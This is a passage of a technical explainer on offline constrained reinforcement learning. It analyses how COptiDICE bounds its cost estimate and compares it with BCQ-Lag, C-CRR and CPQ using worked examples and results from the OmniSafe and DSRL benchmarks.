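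As with C-CRR, the shape of the policy network can still introduce actions that aren't in the log. *AlberDICE* (2023) describes an extreme case with several agents that choose their actions independently. Suppose two vehicles meet at a narrow bridge, and in the log one always goes while the other waits, with each going first half the time. Even with correct weights, weighted imitation would teach each vehicle to go half the time. Because they choose independently, both would go a quarter of the time, which never happens in the log.

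### The bias from single samples

The exact advantage $e$ contains an average over possible next states. A log of continuous states usually shows only one next state for each state and action, so COptiDICE uses

$$\hat e(s,a,s')=\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)+R(s,a)-\lambda C(s,a).$$

This estimate is correct on average, but $L$ applies a convex function to it. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so the training loss is an upper bound on $L$. The two are equal when an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, as in the simulated robots that Lee and colleagues used. When transitions are random, minimising the upper bound can lead to different weights, because a step that ended well gets more weight than one with the same state and action that ended badly.

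Random costs cause the same problem. The vehicle's fast steps cost 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the calculation above used their average of 1. If COptiDICE instead used each step's own cost, without an upper bound, it would give more weight to the fast steps that happened to have no cost. At $\alpha=1$, the weights would be 1.83 for a fast step with no cost and 1.5 for a costly one. The estimated cost would be exactly 0.3, but the vehicle would go fast a third of the time, at a true cost of 0.333.

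| Penalty strength α | λ using average costs | λ using single costs | Share fast (and true cost) using single costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.306 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.389 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.938 | 0.350 | 100% |

With average costs, the policy goes fast 30% of the time in every row. A weaker penalty matters when single costs are used, because it lets the weights of lucky and unlucky steps differ more. At $\alpha=0.1$, the vehicle always goes fast and its true cost is more than three times the limit, but its estimated cost is still 0.3. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the log already has the right proportion of costly steps.

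An extra network can remove the bias. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) train this network, $Q(s,a)$, to predict the average of $r-\lambda c+\gamma\nu(s')$ for each logged state and action, then compute the weight from $Q(s,a)-\nu(s)$. In the vehicle example, this would average over the fast steps with and without a cost and restore the weights of 1.5 and 0.875. The network is part of a larger change to how $\nu$ is trained, which separately affects cost estimates.

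### How much of the method is a single objective

In BCQ-Lag and C-CRR, the critics, the policy and the multiplier depend on one another but have different objectives, so an update that improves one can make another worse. Lee and colleagues present the use of a single function $L$ as COptiDICE's main advantage over such methods.

The claim is accurate for a small problem without the cost upper bound. One convex minimisation finds $\lambda$ and $\nu$, a formula gives the weights, and a division then gives the policy. The claim is weaker with neural networks, because $L$ is convex in the values of $\nu$ but not in the parameters of a network that outputs them. The practical algorithm also updates $\nu$ and $\lambda$ in small steps, using samples of 1,024 logged transitions, and adds a penalty on the network's gradients.

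The upper bound weakens the claim further. It adds a second network and another multiplier, which have their own loss. The multiplier $\lambda$ is then updated using the upper bound, while $\nu$ still minimises $L$, so the two no longer share an objective. Counting the policy, each training step of the full algorithm updates five sets of parameters, compared with three for an actor, a critic and a multiplier.

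The policy network, however, doesn't affect any of the other four. The weights depend only on the log, $\nu$ and $\lambda$, so a poorly trained policy can't distort them, and one could train the policy last. In BCQ-Lag and C-CRR, a poor policy changes the critics' targets, and the resulting errors affect the policy's next update. But in COptiDICE the estimate $\mathbb E_{d^D}[w^*C]$ describes the policy that the weights imply, so if the network imitates that policy badly, the update of $\lambda$ won't correct the difference.

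## How does COptiDICE allow for error in its cost estimate?

COptiDICE allows for error by constraining a deliberately high estimate of the policy's cost. It finds the reweighting of the logged samples that gives the highest cost estimate while staying close to the logged distribution, and it requires that estimate to stay under the limit. The plain version of the method constrains the ordinary estimate $\mathbb E_{d^D}[w^*C]$, with no margin for error.

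### Why the plain estimate leads to violations

When the cost limit restricts the policy, plain COptiDICE raises reward until the estimated cost equals the limit. Any underestimate then becomes a violation.

Suppose the vehicle's log has only 100 steps, of which 20 are fast. Each fast step has an even chance of costing 2, so the log contains ten costly steps on average. If it contains $K$ costly steps, fast driving appears to cost $K/10$ per step, and the limit of 0.3 appears to allow a fast share of $3/K$. At that share, the true cost exceeds the limit whenever $K$ is below ten, which happens in 41% of such logs.

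The errors also don't cancel across logs. A log with six costly steps leads to a fast share of 50%, which is 20 points too high, but a log with fourteen leads to 21%, only 9 points too low. With a very weak penalty $\alpha$, the true cost averages about 0.318 over many logs, even though the estimated cost of fast driving is correct on average.

A standard remedy is the bootstrap, which resamples the log many times and repeats the estimate on each copy to see how much the results vary. Lee and colleagues rejected this as too computationally demanding, because every copy requires solving a separate evaluation problem.

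### The worst case near the data

COptiDICE instead keeps the weights $w$ fixed and changes how often each logged sample $x=(s_0,s,a,s')$ occurs. It replaces the dataset's distribution $d^D$ with the distribution $\tilde p$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\tilde p}\big[w(s,a)\,C(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D)\le\epsilon.$$

This condition limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\tilde p$ from the log to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$, $\tilde p$ must match the log, which gives the ordinary estimate. The weighted shares $\tilde p(s,a)\,w(s,a)$ must also satisfy the Bellman flow constraint, with starting states and transition frequencies taken from $\tilde p$.

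Lagrange multipliers turn this search into a loss to minimise:

$$\ell(\tau,\chi)=\tau\log\mathbb E_{x\sim d^D}\big[\exp\big(h(x)/\tau\big)\big]+\tau\epsilon,$$

$$h(x)=w(s,a)\big(C(s,a)+\gamma\chi(s')-\chi(s)\big)+(1-\gamma)\chi(s_0).$$

Here $\tau$ is the multiplier for the KL limit, and $\chi(s)$ is the multiplier for the flow constraint in state $s$. The quantity $h$ is a sample's weighted cost, adjusted by terms that enforce the flow constraint. The first part of the loss is a soft maximum of $h$, which is close to the average of $h$ when $\tau$ is large and close to its highest value when $\tau$ is small. The second part, $\tau\epsilon$, grows with $\tau$. The minimum of the sum of the two parts is the worst-case cost.

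The worst-case distribution weights each logged sample in proportion to $\exp(h(x)/\tau)$, so samples with a high $h$ count for more. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the minimum of $\ell$ exceeds the cost limit and falls otherwise.

### The vehicle example with a margin

For the policy that goes fast 30% of the time, the weights are 0.875 for slow steps and 1.5 for fast ones. With one state, the flow constraint only requires the weights to average 1 under $\tilde p$, which keeps the share of fast steps at 20%. The worst case can therefore change only the mix of costly and free fast steps. At $\epsilon\approx0.004$, it looks like this:

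| Logged step | Share of log | Weight $w$ | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 0.875 | 80% |
| Fast, cost 0 | 10% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Fast, cost 2 | 10% | 1.5 | 12% |

The estimated cost rises from 0.30 to $0.12\times1.5\times2=0.36$, which is over the limit, so at $\alpha=1$ the multiplier $\lambda$ rises from 0.375 to about 0.69. The vehicle then goes fast 25% of the time, the worst-case estimate is exactly 0.30, and the true cost is 0.25. Reward falls from 1.3 to 1.25. The original estimate was correct in this case, so the policy already met the limit and the adjustment reduced reward without improving compliance.

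This calculation uses each logged step's own cost in the upper bound but the average cost of fast driving in the weights. If the bound also used the average, every fast step would cost 1, and the worst case would stay at 0.30 for any $\epsilon$. Lee and colleagues write the cost as a fixed function $C(s,a)$, so their derivation covers random variation in the state that follows an action but not noise in the cost itself.

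Using each step's own cost in the weights as well brings back the single-sample bias, which gave a true cost of 0.333 at $\alpha=1$. The upper bound would reduce this cost to about 0.305. But at $\alpha=0.1$ the vehicle would still always go fast, at a true cost of 1, because a margin for sampling error is far too small to correct a bias of that size.

### How ε sets the margin

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show that a worst case of this kind is approximately the ordinary average plus a margin. With the plain KL divergence, the margin is $\sqrt{2\epsilon V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the quantity averaged. For the vehicle, $V$ is the part of the variance in weighted cost that the flow constraint leaves free. This is 0.45, which gives a margin of 0.06. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by four roughly doubles the margin:

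| ε | Worst-case cost of the 30% policy | Share fast (and true cost) under the bound | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 27% | 1.27 |
| 0.004 | 0.36 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 0.016 | 0.42 | 22% | 1.22 |

A larger $\epsilon$ lowers reward when the log is representative but prevents more violations when it isn't. Among the 100-step logs, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.0041 cuts the share that lead to a violation from 41% to 13%.

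Duchi and colleagues also show how to choose the radius for a given confidence level. For a 95% upper bound on an average of $n$ independent samples, their rule gives a plain KL radius of about $1.35/n$, or 0.0135 for 100 steps. With that value, 5.8% of the 100-step logs lead to a violation, close to the intended 5%.

In their tests on small problems, Lee and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 divided by the number of trajectories, which had up to 50 steps each. If all steps were independent, $\epsilon$ would be as much as $5/n$, well above the value for 95% confidence. If the steps within a trajectory were perfectly correlated, the margin would be less than half a standard error, giving about 67% confidence. The confidence level therefore depends on how correlated the steps are.

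No value of $\epsilon$ can add a cost that the log doesn't contain. If none of the logged fast steps had a cost, the upper bound for fast driving would be zero. With only three fast steps in the log, this would happen one time in eight.

### The guarantee that COptiDICE gives up

Lee and colleagues adapted the bound from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation method that computes a confidence interval for the value of a fixed policy, using data from unknown behaviour policies. Like COptiDICE, CoinDICE searches over distributions close to that of the logged data, but it recomputes $w$ for each one, so the weighted samples always describe the policy under evaluation. *CoinDICE* proves that the interval's coverage approaches the chosen confidence level as the dataset grows, assuming that transitions are independent and the underlying optimisation problem has a unique solution.

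Dai and colleagues checked the coverage on 200 random datasets per setting. It was closer to the intended level than with earlier methods on a slippery grid world and on a taxi problem with 2,000 states. Coverage was worse on a simulated robot arm, where the method used neural networks. They suggest that the optimisation probably found only an approximate solution there.

Recomputing $w$ requires a nested optimisation, with a maximisation over $w$ around a minimisation over the multipliers. The multipliers also depend on actions sampled from the policy, and those actions may not be in the log. COptiDICE would have to repeat this optimisation as its policy changed during training. Instead, it reuses its existing $w$, which leaves a single minimisation, and its $\chi$ depends only on states.

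With this simplification, the proof of asymptotic coverage no longer applies. The simplification makes almost no difference in the one-state example, where CoinDICE's worst case for the 30% policy is also about 0.360. It matters more when the transitions are uncertain.

Suppose a road has icy stretches, there is no discounting, and the policy matches the logged behavior, so every weight is 1. An ordinary step leads to ice one time in nine. An icy step has a cost of 1 and always leads back to ordinary road, so the average cost is 0.1. At $\epsilon=0.004$, CoinDICE raises the chance of reaching ice and recalculates how often the policy is on ice, which gives an upper bound of 0.124. COptiDICE keeps the weights fixed, so it must also raise the logged share of icy steps, which uses up part of the KL allowance. Its bound is 0.118, so its margin above the average is about a quarter smaller. In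 a large sample of independent steps, an $\epsilon$ chosen for 95% coverage would give COptiDICE about 89%.

Even CoinDICE's guarantee applies only to a policy chosen without using the data. COptiDICE optimises its policy on the same dataset it uses to compute the bound, which favours policies whose cost looks lower in that dataset than it really is. Its $\epsilon$ therefore controls how cautious the method is, but doesn't give the probability that the policy meets the cost limit. *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* (Polosky, da Silva and colleagues) instead gives cost bounds that hold for finite datasets.

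### Errors in computing the bound

The loss $\ell$ takes the logarithm of an average over the whole dataset, but COptiDICE estimates that average from a small batch of samples at each training step. Because the logarithm is concave, the batch estimates of it are too low on average. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that related worst-case measures have the same bias and shows that it shrinks as batches grow. The bias lowers the cost bound, which makes violations more likely.

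For small $\epsilon$, the bias is roughly $\tau\epsilon$ divided by the batch size. In the vehicle example, $\tau$ is about 7.4. Lee and colleagues used a batch size of 1,024, which would give a bias of 0.00003 in this example. A batch size of ten would give 0.003.

Published results differ on how large a batch needs to be. Levy and colleagues found the error negligible in image classification with batches as small as ten. For the KL version, *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) found that the simple batch estimate had trouble with small batches but performed well with batches of 1,000. For KL limits, *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) derives a bound on the bias that shrinks with the square root of the batch size.

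Poor training of $\tau$ and $\chi$, by contrast, makes the policy more cautious. The worst-case cost is the minimum of $\ell$, so values of $\tau$ and $\chi$ that don't minimize $\ell$ give a higher estimate. In the vehicle example, leaving $\chi$ at zero would raise the bound from 0.36 to at least 0.38.

Errors in the weights $w$ are more dangerous. If the weight for fast steps were 1.4 instead of 1.5, no distribution within $\epsilon=0.004$ of the log would make the weights average 1. The search would then have no solution and $\ell$ would have no minimum, so continued training would push the supposed upper bound down indefinitely, and $\lambda$ would fall with it. COptiDICE's weights satisfy the flow constraint only approximately, because it trains $\nu$, which determines them, at the same time as $\chi$. Small training steps would slow this failure but not prevent it.

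### Tests on random problems

Lee and colleagues tested the bound in 10,000 runs, each on a new random problem with 50 states, four actions and a cost limit of 0.1. Each action could lead to any of four states, and the only reward was at a hard-to-reach goal. One action always had zero cost, so a safe policy always existed. The other three had random costs between 0 and 1, mostly near 0 or near 1. These costs were fixed for each state and action, so the uncertainty came from the transitions.

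The behaviour policy had a cost of either 0.09, just within the limit, or 0.11, just over it. In both cases its reward was 90% of the way from that of a random policy to the optimum. Each dataset contained between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. Lee and colleagues compared COptiDICE and its plain version with three baselines:

- behaviour cloning;
- a maximum-likelihood model, which estimates transition probabilities from the log and solves the resulting problem exactly;
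- C-SPIBB, which adds a Lagrange multiplier for cost to SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), a method that follows the behaviour policy where data are scarce.

With safe data, the policy optimised on the maximum-likelihood model severely violated the cost limit on small datasets and didn't improve on the behaviour policy's reward. The optimisation treated the estimated transitions as exact and exploited the state-action pairs with the least data. C-SPIBB and plain COptiDICE improved reward consistently and had lower costs than the model-based policy, but they still didn't reliably meet the limit. Full COptiDICE kept to the limit much more strictly and achieved higher reward than C-SPIBB and the model-based policy.

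With unsafe data, only full COptiDICE generally met the cost limit. Behaviour cloning approached the behaviour policy's cost of 0.11 as the data grew, so it settled about 10% over the limit. The most informative result is the contrast between full and plain COptiDICE, which differ only in the cost bound. Staying close to the data did not make the plain version safe.

The bound reduced reward most on the smallest datasets because the rule for $\epsilon$ sets a larger margin when there is less data. Going from 2,000 trajectories to 10 raises $\epsilon$ from 0.00005 to 0.01, which makes the margin about 14 times as large for the same variance. COptiDICE still earned more reward on the smallest datasets than the maximum-likelihood model.

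Lee and colleagues report average costs across the 10,000 runs, not the share of runs that exceeded the limit, so an average below 0.1 could still include many violations. The behaviour policies' costs were also within 10% of the limit, so a modest margin was enough to learn a safe policy from unsafe data.

COptiDICE kept its advantage when Lee and colleagues varied the setup. They tried cost limits from 0.08 to 0.12 on the same data, and the other methods failed most clearly at 0.08 and 0.09. They also mixed trajectories from the safe and unsafe behaviour policies in proportions of 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, and the results were like those for the policy that supplied most of the data. When the behaviour policy used only two or three of the four actions, COptiDICE still had the best trade-off between reward and cost.

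## How well do the three methods respect cost limits in tests?

COptiDICE was the least likely to exceed its cost limit on simulated robots when its own designers tested it. In tests by two other groups, it usually exceeded the limit, as did the Q-learning methods tested with it. Lee and colleagues compared COptiDICE with C-CRR, and Liu and colleagues compared it with BCQ-Lag. Only the library OmniSafe reports results for all three methods.

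### Robot control in the Real-World RL suite

The Real-World RL suite adds safety constraints to standard simulated control tasks. A step has a cost of 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 0.1 allows violations on 10% of steps. Lee and colleagues used four tasks:

| Task | What the constraint restricts | Cost limit per step | Logged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing up a pole on a cart) | Cart position | 0.1 | 1,000 |
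| Walker | Joint speed | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Quadruped | Joint angle | 0.3 | 5,000 |
| Humanoid | Joint angle | 0.3 | 5,000 |

Each task comes with several possible constraints, and the researchers chose the one that an online constrained agent had the most trouble meeting.

No standard dataset existed, so the researchers made their own. They trained an online constrained algorithm under many different cost limits and saved copies of its policy at regular intervals. From this pool they sampled trajectories until a chosen share β met the limit. The safe trajectories tended to have low reward and the unsafe ones high reward.

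The main tests used a β of 0.8, to imitate an operator who is usually careful but sometimes experiments. Besides C-CRR and the two versions of COptiDICE, Lee and colleagues tested behaviour cloning and ordinary CRR, which ignores cost. They ran each test five times and published the results as curves, without a table.

Behaviour cloning generally met the limit but earned very little reward. CRR earned much more but didn't reliably meet the limit. C-CRR had a lower cost than cloning on Walker, Quadruped and Humanoid, but also a clearly lower reward. Cloning was already mostly safe on these datasets, so C-CRR gave up reward to reduce cost further than the limit generally required. A multiplier $\lambda$ that is too high would have this effect. C-CRR's published formula appears to compare a discounted total with a per-step limit, which would make $\lambda$ too high.

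Plain COptiDICE frequently exceeded the cost limit. The full version, which constrains an upper bound on cost, was more robust than every other method and earned significantly more reward than cloning. Raising $\epsilon$, which sets the size of the safety margin, made the policy more cautious, as expected from the theory.

When the researchers lowered β to 0.5 and then to 0.2 on Walker, both reward and cost rose for every method. C-CRR no longer met the limit, and plain COptiDICE far exceeded it when most trajectories were unsafe. The full version of COptiDICE again respected the limit best because of its cost bound, as in the tests on small random problems.

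These results favour COptiDICE partly because of how the tests were set up. Lee and colleagues built C-CRR themselves because they knew of no existing offline constrained method for continuous actions. They tried three values of COptiDICE's penalty $\alpha$ for each task but describe no similar search for C-CRR, so a better-tuned C-CRR might have lost less reward.

### OmniSafe's circle tasks

OmniSafe's table covers two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In both, a robot earns reward for driving around a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a permitted zone. The robot is a simple point-like body in PointCircle and has two driven wheels in CarCircle. The cost limit is 25 per episode, and β is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The imitation baseline, VAE-BC, trains a variational autoencoder to copy the logged actions without using rewards or costs.

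Each cell gives the cost, with the reward in brackets:

| Task | β | Imitation | C-CRR | BCQ-Lag | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 0.25 | 109.9 (43.7) | 127.3 (45.5) | 113.4 (43.3) | 67.1 (40.7) |
| PointCircle | 0.5 | 62.3 (42.8) | 97.2 (46.0) | 95.1 (44.7) | 53.9 (39.6) |
| PointCircle | 0.75 | 41.3 (40.2) | 49.9 (40.7) | 85.4 (42.9) | 70.4 (41.0) |
| CarCircle | 0.25 | 150.5 (19.6) | 122.6 (18.5) | 125.4 (18.9) | 90.9 (17.3) |
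| CarCircle | 0.5 | 126.0 (18.7) | 89.5 (17.2) | 108.1 (18.1) | 70.5 (16.4) |
| CarCircle | 0.75 | 85.5 (17.3) | 48.4 (15.7) | 77.5 (17.1) | 49.4 (15.6) |

None of the 18 results for the three constrained methods is within the limit. The lowest, C-CRR's 48.4 on the safest CarCircle data, is almost twice the limit, and the highest is five times the limit.

On PointCircle, C-CRR and BCQ-Lag had higher costs than imitation at every β. At a β of 0.75, imitation had the lowest cost, 41.3, and earned at most 6% less reward than the other methods. On CarCircle, all three constrained methods had lower costs than imitation on every dataset. COptiDICE cut the cost by about 40% or more on each dataset and lost 10% to 12% of the reward.

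A high β doesn't guarantee that imitation is safe, because β measures the share of trajectories that are safe and ignores how costly the others are. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and three logged trajectories cost 10 each while a fourth costs 150. β is 0.75, but the average cost is 45, so a policy that copied this mixture would exceed the limit. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, cloning was mostly safe at a β of 0.8, so the unsafe trajectories there can't have exceeded the limit by as much.

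Safer data usually lowered costs, but COptiDICE's cost on PointCircle rose from 53.9 to 70.4 when β rose from 0.5 to 0.75. The original table lists ± values of about 12 and 13 for these two results, so chance might explain part of the rise. BCQ-Lag had the largest ± value on five of the six datasets, up to 33 on a mean cost of 95. This could be because its multiplier oscillates during training, which makes the final policy depend on when training stops.

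Comparing a discounted cost total directly with the episode limit could also explain some of the violations. With 500-step episodes and a discount factor of 0.99, that mistake would keep $\lambda$ from rising until the cost reached about 125 per episode. Ten of the twelve results for C-CRR and BCQ-Lag are below that figure, and the other two are barely above it. This explanation is a guess, because the benchmark page doesn't specify which units the comparison uses.

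The table also deserves some caution because it comes from a copy of the documentation at a different address from the official site that Ji and colleagues name. The page calls the results a velocity benchmark and lists PointCircle twice where it should list both tasks. Its sample commands train on a task other than these two, so they don't establish how many runs produced each figure.

### How DSRL scores a policy

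The benchmark by Liu and colleagues is much larger. Its datasets, called DSRL (Datasets for Safe RL), contain more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium has 21 navigation and running tasks, Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight similar tasks with shorter episodes, and the driving simulator MetaDrive has nine tasks with varying roads and traffic.

The benchmark trains each method under three cost limits per task: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. For each limit it uses three random seeds and tests each final policy for 20 episodes, so each score is based on 180 episodes.

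Normalised cost is the measured cost divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation. Normalised reward is scaled so that the lowest reward recorded for the task is 0 and the highest is 1, but a policy can score outside this range. The published score averages each quantity over the three limits.

That average doesn't show whether a policy meets each limit. Suppose a policy has costs of 10, 20 and 100 under limits of 20, 40 and 80. Its normalised costs are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.25, which average 0.75, so it counts as safe even though it breaks the loosest limit. A policy can also fail on average while meeting most limits. If its cost is 40 under all three limits, its normalised costs are 2, 1 and 0.5, which average 1.17.

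The strictest limit has the most influence on the average. For a policy whose cost is the same at every limit, the limit of 20 contributes four sevenths of the average and the limit of 80 only one seventh. Such a policy passes if its cost is below about 34.

### What DSRL found

The 2024 journal version of the benchmark gives results for all 38 tasks. In the table below, the suite columns show the average normalised cost, with the normalised reward in brackets. The last column gives the number of tasks on which a method's average normalised cost is below 1.

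| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 3.03 (0.46) | 3.36 (0.64) | 2.06 (0.42) | 7 of 38 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) | 31 of 38 |
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 (0.50) | 3.11 (0.74) | 2.05 (0.54) | 8 of 38 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.70 (0.39) | 3.80 (0.48) | 0.39 (0.02) | 14 of 38 |
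| CPQ | 2.79 (0.27) | 1.12 (0.33) | 0.06 (−0.06) | 20 of 38 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 (0.37) | 2.55 (0.55) | 2.77 (0.58) | 8 of 38 |

BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE each met the limit on only one more task than imitation of the whole dataset, which uses no cost information. BCQ-Lag had higher costs than imitation on 25 of the 38 tasks, and COptiDICE did on 23.

Some of their successes also have little to do with the constraint. On six of the eight tasks where BCQ-Lag was safe, imitating all the data was safe too. The other two were Walker2dVelocity, a walking task with a speed limit, and one MetaDrive task, where BCQ-Lag met the limit but imitation did not. COptiDICE met the limit on four tasks where imitation did not, but it also broke the limit on three tasks where imitation met it.

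A simple remedy is to remove every trajectory that exceeds the limit and clone the rest. This met the limit on 31 tasks, but when it failed, it could exceed the limit by a wide margin. On CarCircle2, a harder version of the task that OmniSafe used, its normalised cost was 3.38, even though every trajectory it copied was within the limit. A cloned policy makes small mistakes, which can lead it into states that don't appear in the safe trajectories.

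This remedy reduces reward. On the eight tasks where BCQ-Lag met the limit, it earned more than safe imitation on six and the same on the other two. In a task of steering a point robot to a goal, for example, BCQ-Lag earned 0.71 and safe imitation earned 0.43. A constraint can therefore be worth having when it works. COptiDICE did less well on the eight tasks where it met the limit, earning more than safe imitation on three, the same on one and less on four.

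CPQ met the limit on 20 tasks, but on 14 of them its normalised reward was below 0.05. On MetaDrive its average reward was slightly lower than that of the worst recorded trajectories. BEAR-Lag's average reward there was also low, at 0.02. A vehicle that barely drives seldom causes an accident, so low costs like these mean little unless the reward is also reported. On the two CarButton tasks, in which a car-like robot has to reach a marked button, CPQ instead failed to keep costs low, with normalised costs of 9.7 and 12.5.

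Liu and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to errors in estimated cost. They report that COptiDICE varies between the same extremes as the Q-learning methods, although it has no cost critic.

The 2023 preprint of the benchmark reports an average normalised cost of 1.54 for COptiDICE in Safety-Gymnasium, compared with 2.65 in the journal version. The scores for individual tasks are the same in both, but the preprint's main table covers only 15 of the 21 tasks. The omitted tasks include the four circle tasks, where COptiDICE's normalised costs were between 5.5 and 8.6.

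### Two tasks that reverse the ranking

Neither BCQ-Lag nor COptiDICE is consistently safer. COptiDICE had the lower cost on 17 tasks and BCQ-Lag on 21, and two examples show how far apart they can be:

| Task | BCQ-Lag: cost (reward) | COptiDICE: cost (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 18.21 (1.05) | 0.00 (0.65) |
| MetaDrive easydense | 0.47 (0.26) | 2.54 (0.50) |

HalfCheetahVelocity rewards a running robot for moving fast but adds a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. BCQ-Lag earned more reward than any trajectory in the dataset, but it also incurred more cost. The highest cost in the dataset is 250, and a policy with that cost at all three limits would have a normalised average of 7.3. BCQ-Lag's average was 18.21, so at least one of its policies had a far higher cost than any recorded trajectory.

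Optimisation against a faulty critic can't be the whole explanation, because imitating all the data scored 13.1 on the same task. A policy that blends many logged runners might run slightly too fast on every step, which incurs much more cost than doing so occasionally. COptiDICE incurred no cost but earned much less reward.

Whether BCQ-Lag or COptiDICE looks safer in Safety-Gymnasium depends on this one task. With the task included, BCQ-Lag has the higher average cost, at 3.29 versus 2.65 for COptiDICE. Without it, COptiDICE's average is higher, at 2.78 versus 2.55. Cost can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so one very high cost can outweigh several low ones in the average.

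On the MetaDrive task easydense, by contrast, BCQ-Lag stayed within the cost limit, while COptiDICE exceeded it with a normalised cost of 2.54. BCQ-Lag earned about half as much reward as COptiDICE. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on all nine MetaDrive tasks.

### Less data, skewed data and outliers

Liu and colleagues also altered the datasets to imitate imperfect data collection. Removing trajectories raised most methods' costs. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data. Both rely on a cost critic, which has to extrapolate more when the dataset is smaller.

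Two other tests changed which trajectories were available. In a "tempting" dataset, the researchers removed the high-reward trajectories from the lower half of the cost range, so that high rewards came only with high costs. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, methods trained on this dataset usually had higher rewards and higher costs. Removing the high-reward trajectories from the upper half of the cost range instead tended to reduce costs.

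The outlier test imitates logs in which dangerous behaviour appears to have gone well. Liu and colleagues relabelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories to show a high reward and a cost below the limit. Several methods then performed much worse. In Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ's reward fell substantially and its cost rose.

Averaging over many logged steps partly protects against such errors. In the vehicle example, half of the fast steps have a cost of 2. If the log recorded a cost of 0 for 10% of these, fast driving would appear to cost 0.9 per step instead of 1, and the limit of 0.3 would appear to allow 33% of steps to be fast. The true cost would be 0.333, a modest violation. CPQ may be more fragile because it counts an action's reward only when the estimated cost is within the limit, so a small change in an estimate near the limit can make a dangerous action's reward count in full.

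### Why the benchmarks disagree

OmniSafe and DSRL both include the easier version of PointCircle, so their results can be compared directly. In OmniSafe, COptiDICE had a lower cost than BCQ-Lag on all three PointCircle datasets, at 54 to 70 per episode compared with 85 to 113. In DSRL, COptiDICE's normalised cost was 5.51, more than twice BCQ-Lag's 2.38. If each method's cost was the same at all three of DSRL's limits, these scores correspond to about 189 per episode for COptiDICE and 82 for BCQ-Lag. Most of the disagreement is therefore in COptiDICE's results. Since the task is the same, the difference must come from the data, the limits or the programs.

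The datasets differ in how much safe behaviour they contain. Lee and colleagues fixed the share of safe trajectories, at 80% in most tests. Liu and colleagues combined data from several online algorithms trained under many cost limits, then thinned out trajectories with similar reward and cost. The resulting datasets cover a wide range of behaviour, but safe trajectories may be rare in them. If a dataset's costs were spread evenly from 0 to 200, 10% of its trajectories would meet a limit of 20, and 40% would meet a limit of 80.

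A trajectory can also be safe by luck. Liu and colleagues point out that some navigation tasks place the robot, the goal and the obstacles at random, so the robot sometimes has a clear path and reaches the goal without incurring any cost. The same policy may incur a high cost from most other starting positions.

The limits also differ when converted to cost per step. Lee and colleagues allowed 0.1 or 0.3 per step. OmniSafe's limit of 25 over 500 steps is 0.05 per step, and DSRL's limits for 1,000-step Safety-Gymnasium tasks range from 0.02 to 0.08. The tasks define cost differently, so a lower limit is not always harder to meet. But the same error in estimated cost is larger relative to a low limit. If a policy's estimated cost equals the limit but is 0.02 per step too low, the policy exceeds a limit of 0.3 by 7% and a limit of 0.02 by 100%.

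Episode length may matter too. Liu and colleagues observe that the circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym are defined almost identically, yet many methods are safe only in Bullet-Safety-Gym. They suggest that shorter episodes make training easier. With a car-like robot, BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit in both, but its normalised cost was 5.25 in Safety-Gymnasium's 500-step version and 1.89 in Bullet-Safety-Gym's 300-step version. Errors accumulate over longer episodes, which could explain the gap, but the robots, limits and datasets also differ.

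Liu and colleagues chose settings by running trained policies in the simulator, which a real offline user couldn't do. They wanted to measure each method at its best. They first tuned without a cost limit, then adjusted the safety settings at a limit of 40, so those settings may suit a limit of 10 less well. Even with this tuning, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE each failed on 30 tasks, and their results would probably be worse without a simulator.

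The programs also differ. The DSRL version of BCQ-Lag uses the PID rule for $\lambda$, with the same three gains on every task. For COptiDICE, Lee and colleagues used batches of 1,024 samples, while Liu and colleagues used 512. The DSRL paper doesn't list COptiDICE's values of $\alpha$ or $\epsilon$ and leaves such settings to the code. A small $\epsilon$ would make the full method behave much like the plain version, which also broke its limits in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

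The spread of the DSRL scores suggests that COptiDICE hardly responded to the limit on some tasks. If a policy has the same cost under limits of 20, 40 and 80, its normalised costs are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, with a standard deviation of 53% of their mean. COptiDICE's reported figure is also about 53% on all four circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. This evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmark doesn't seem to calculate the spread the same way for every method. Imitation of all the data ignores the limit by design, so it should show a similar spread, but its spread on these tasks is much smaller.

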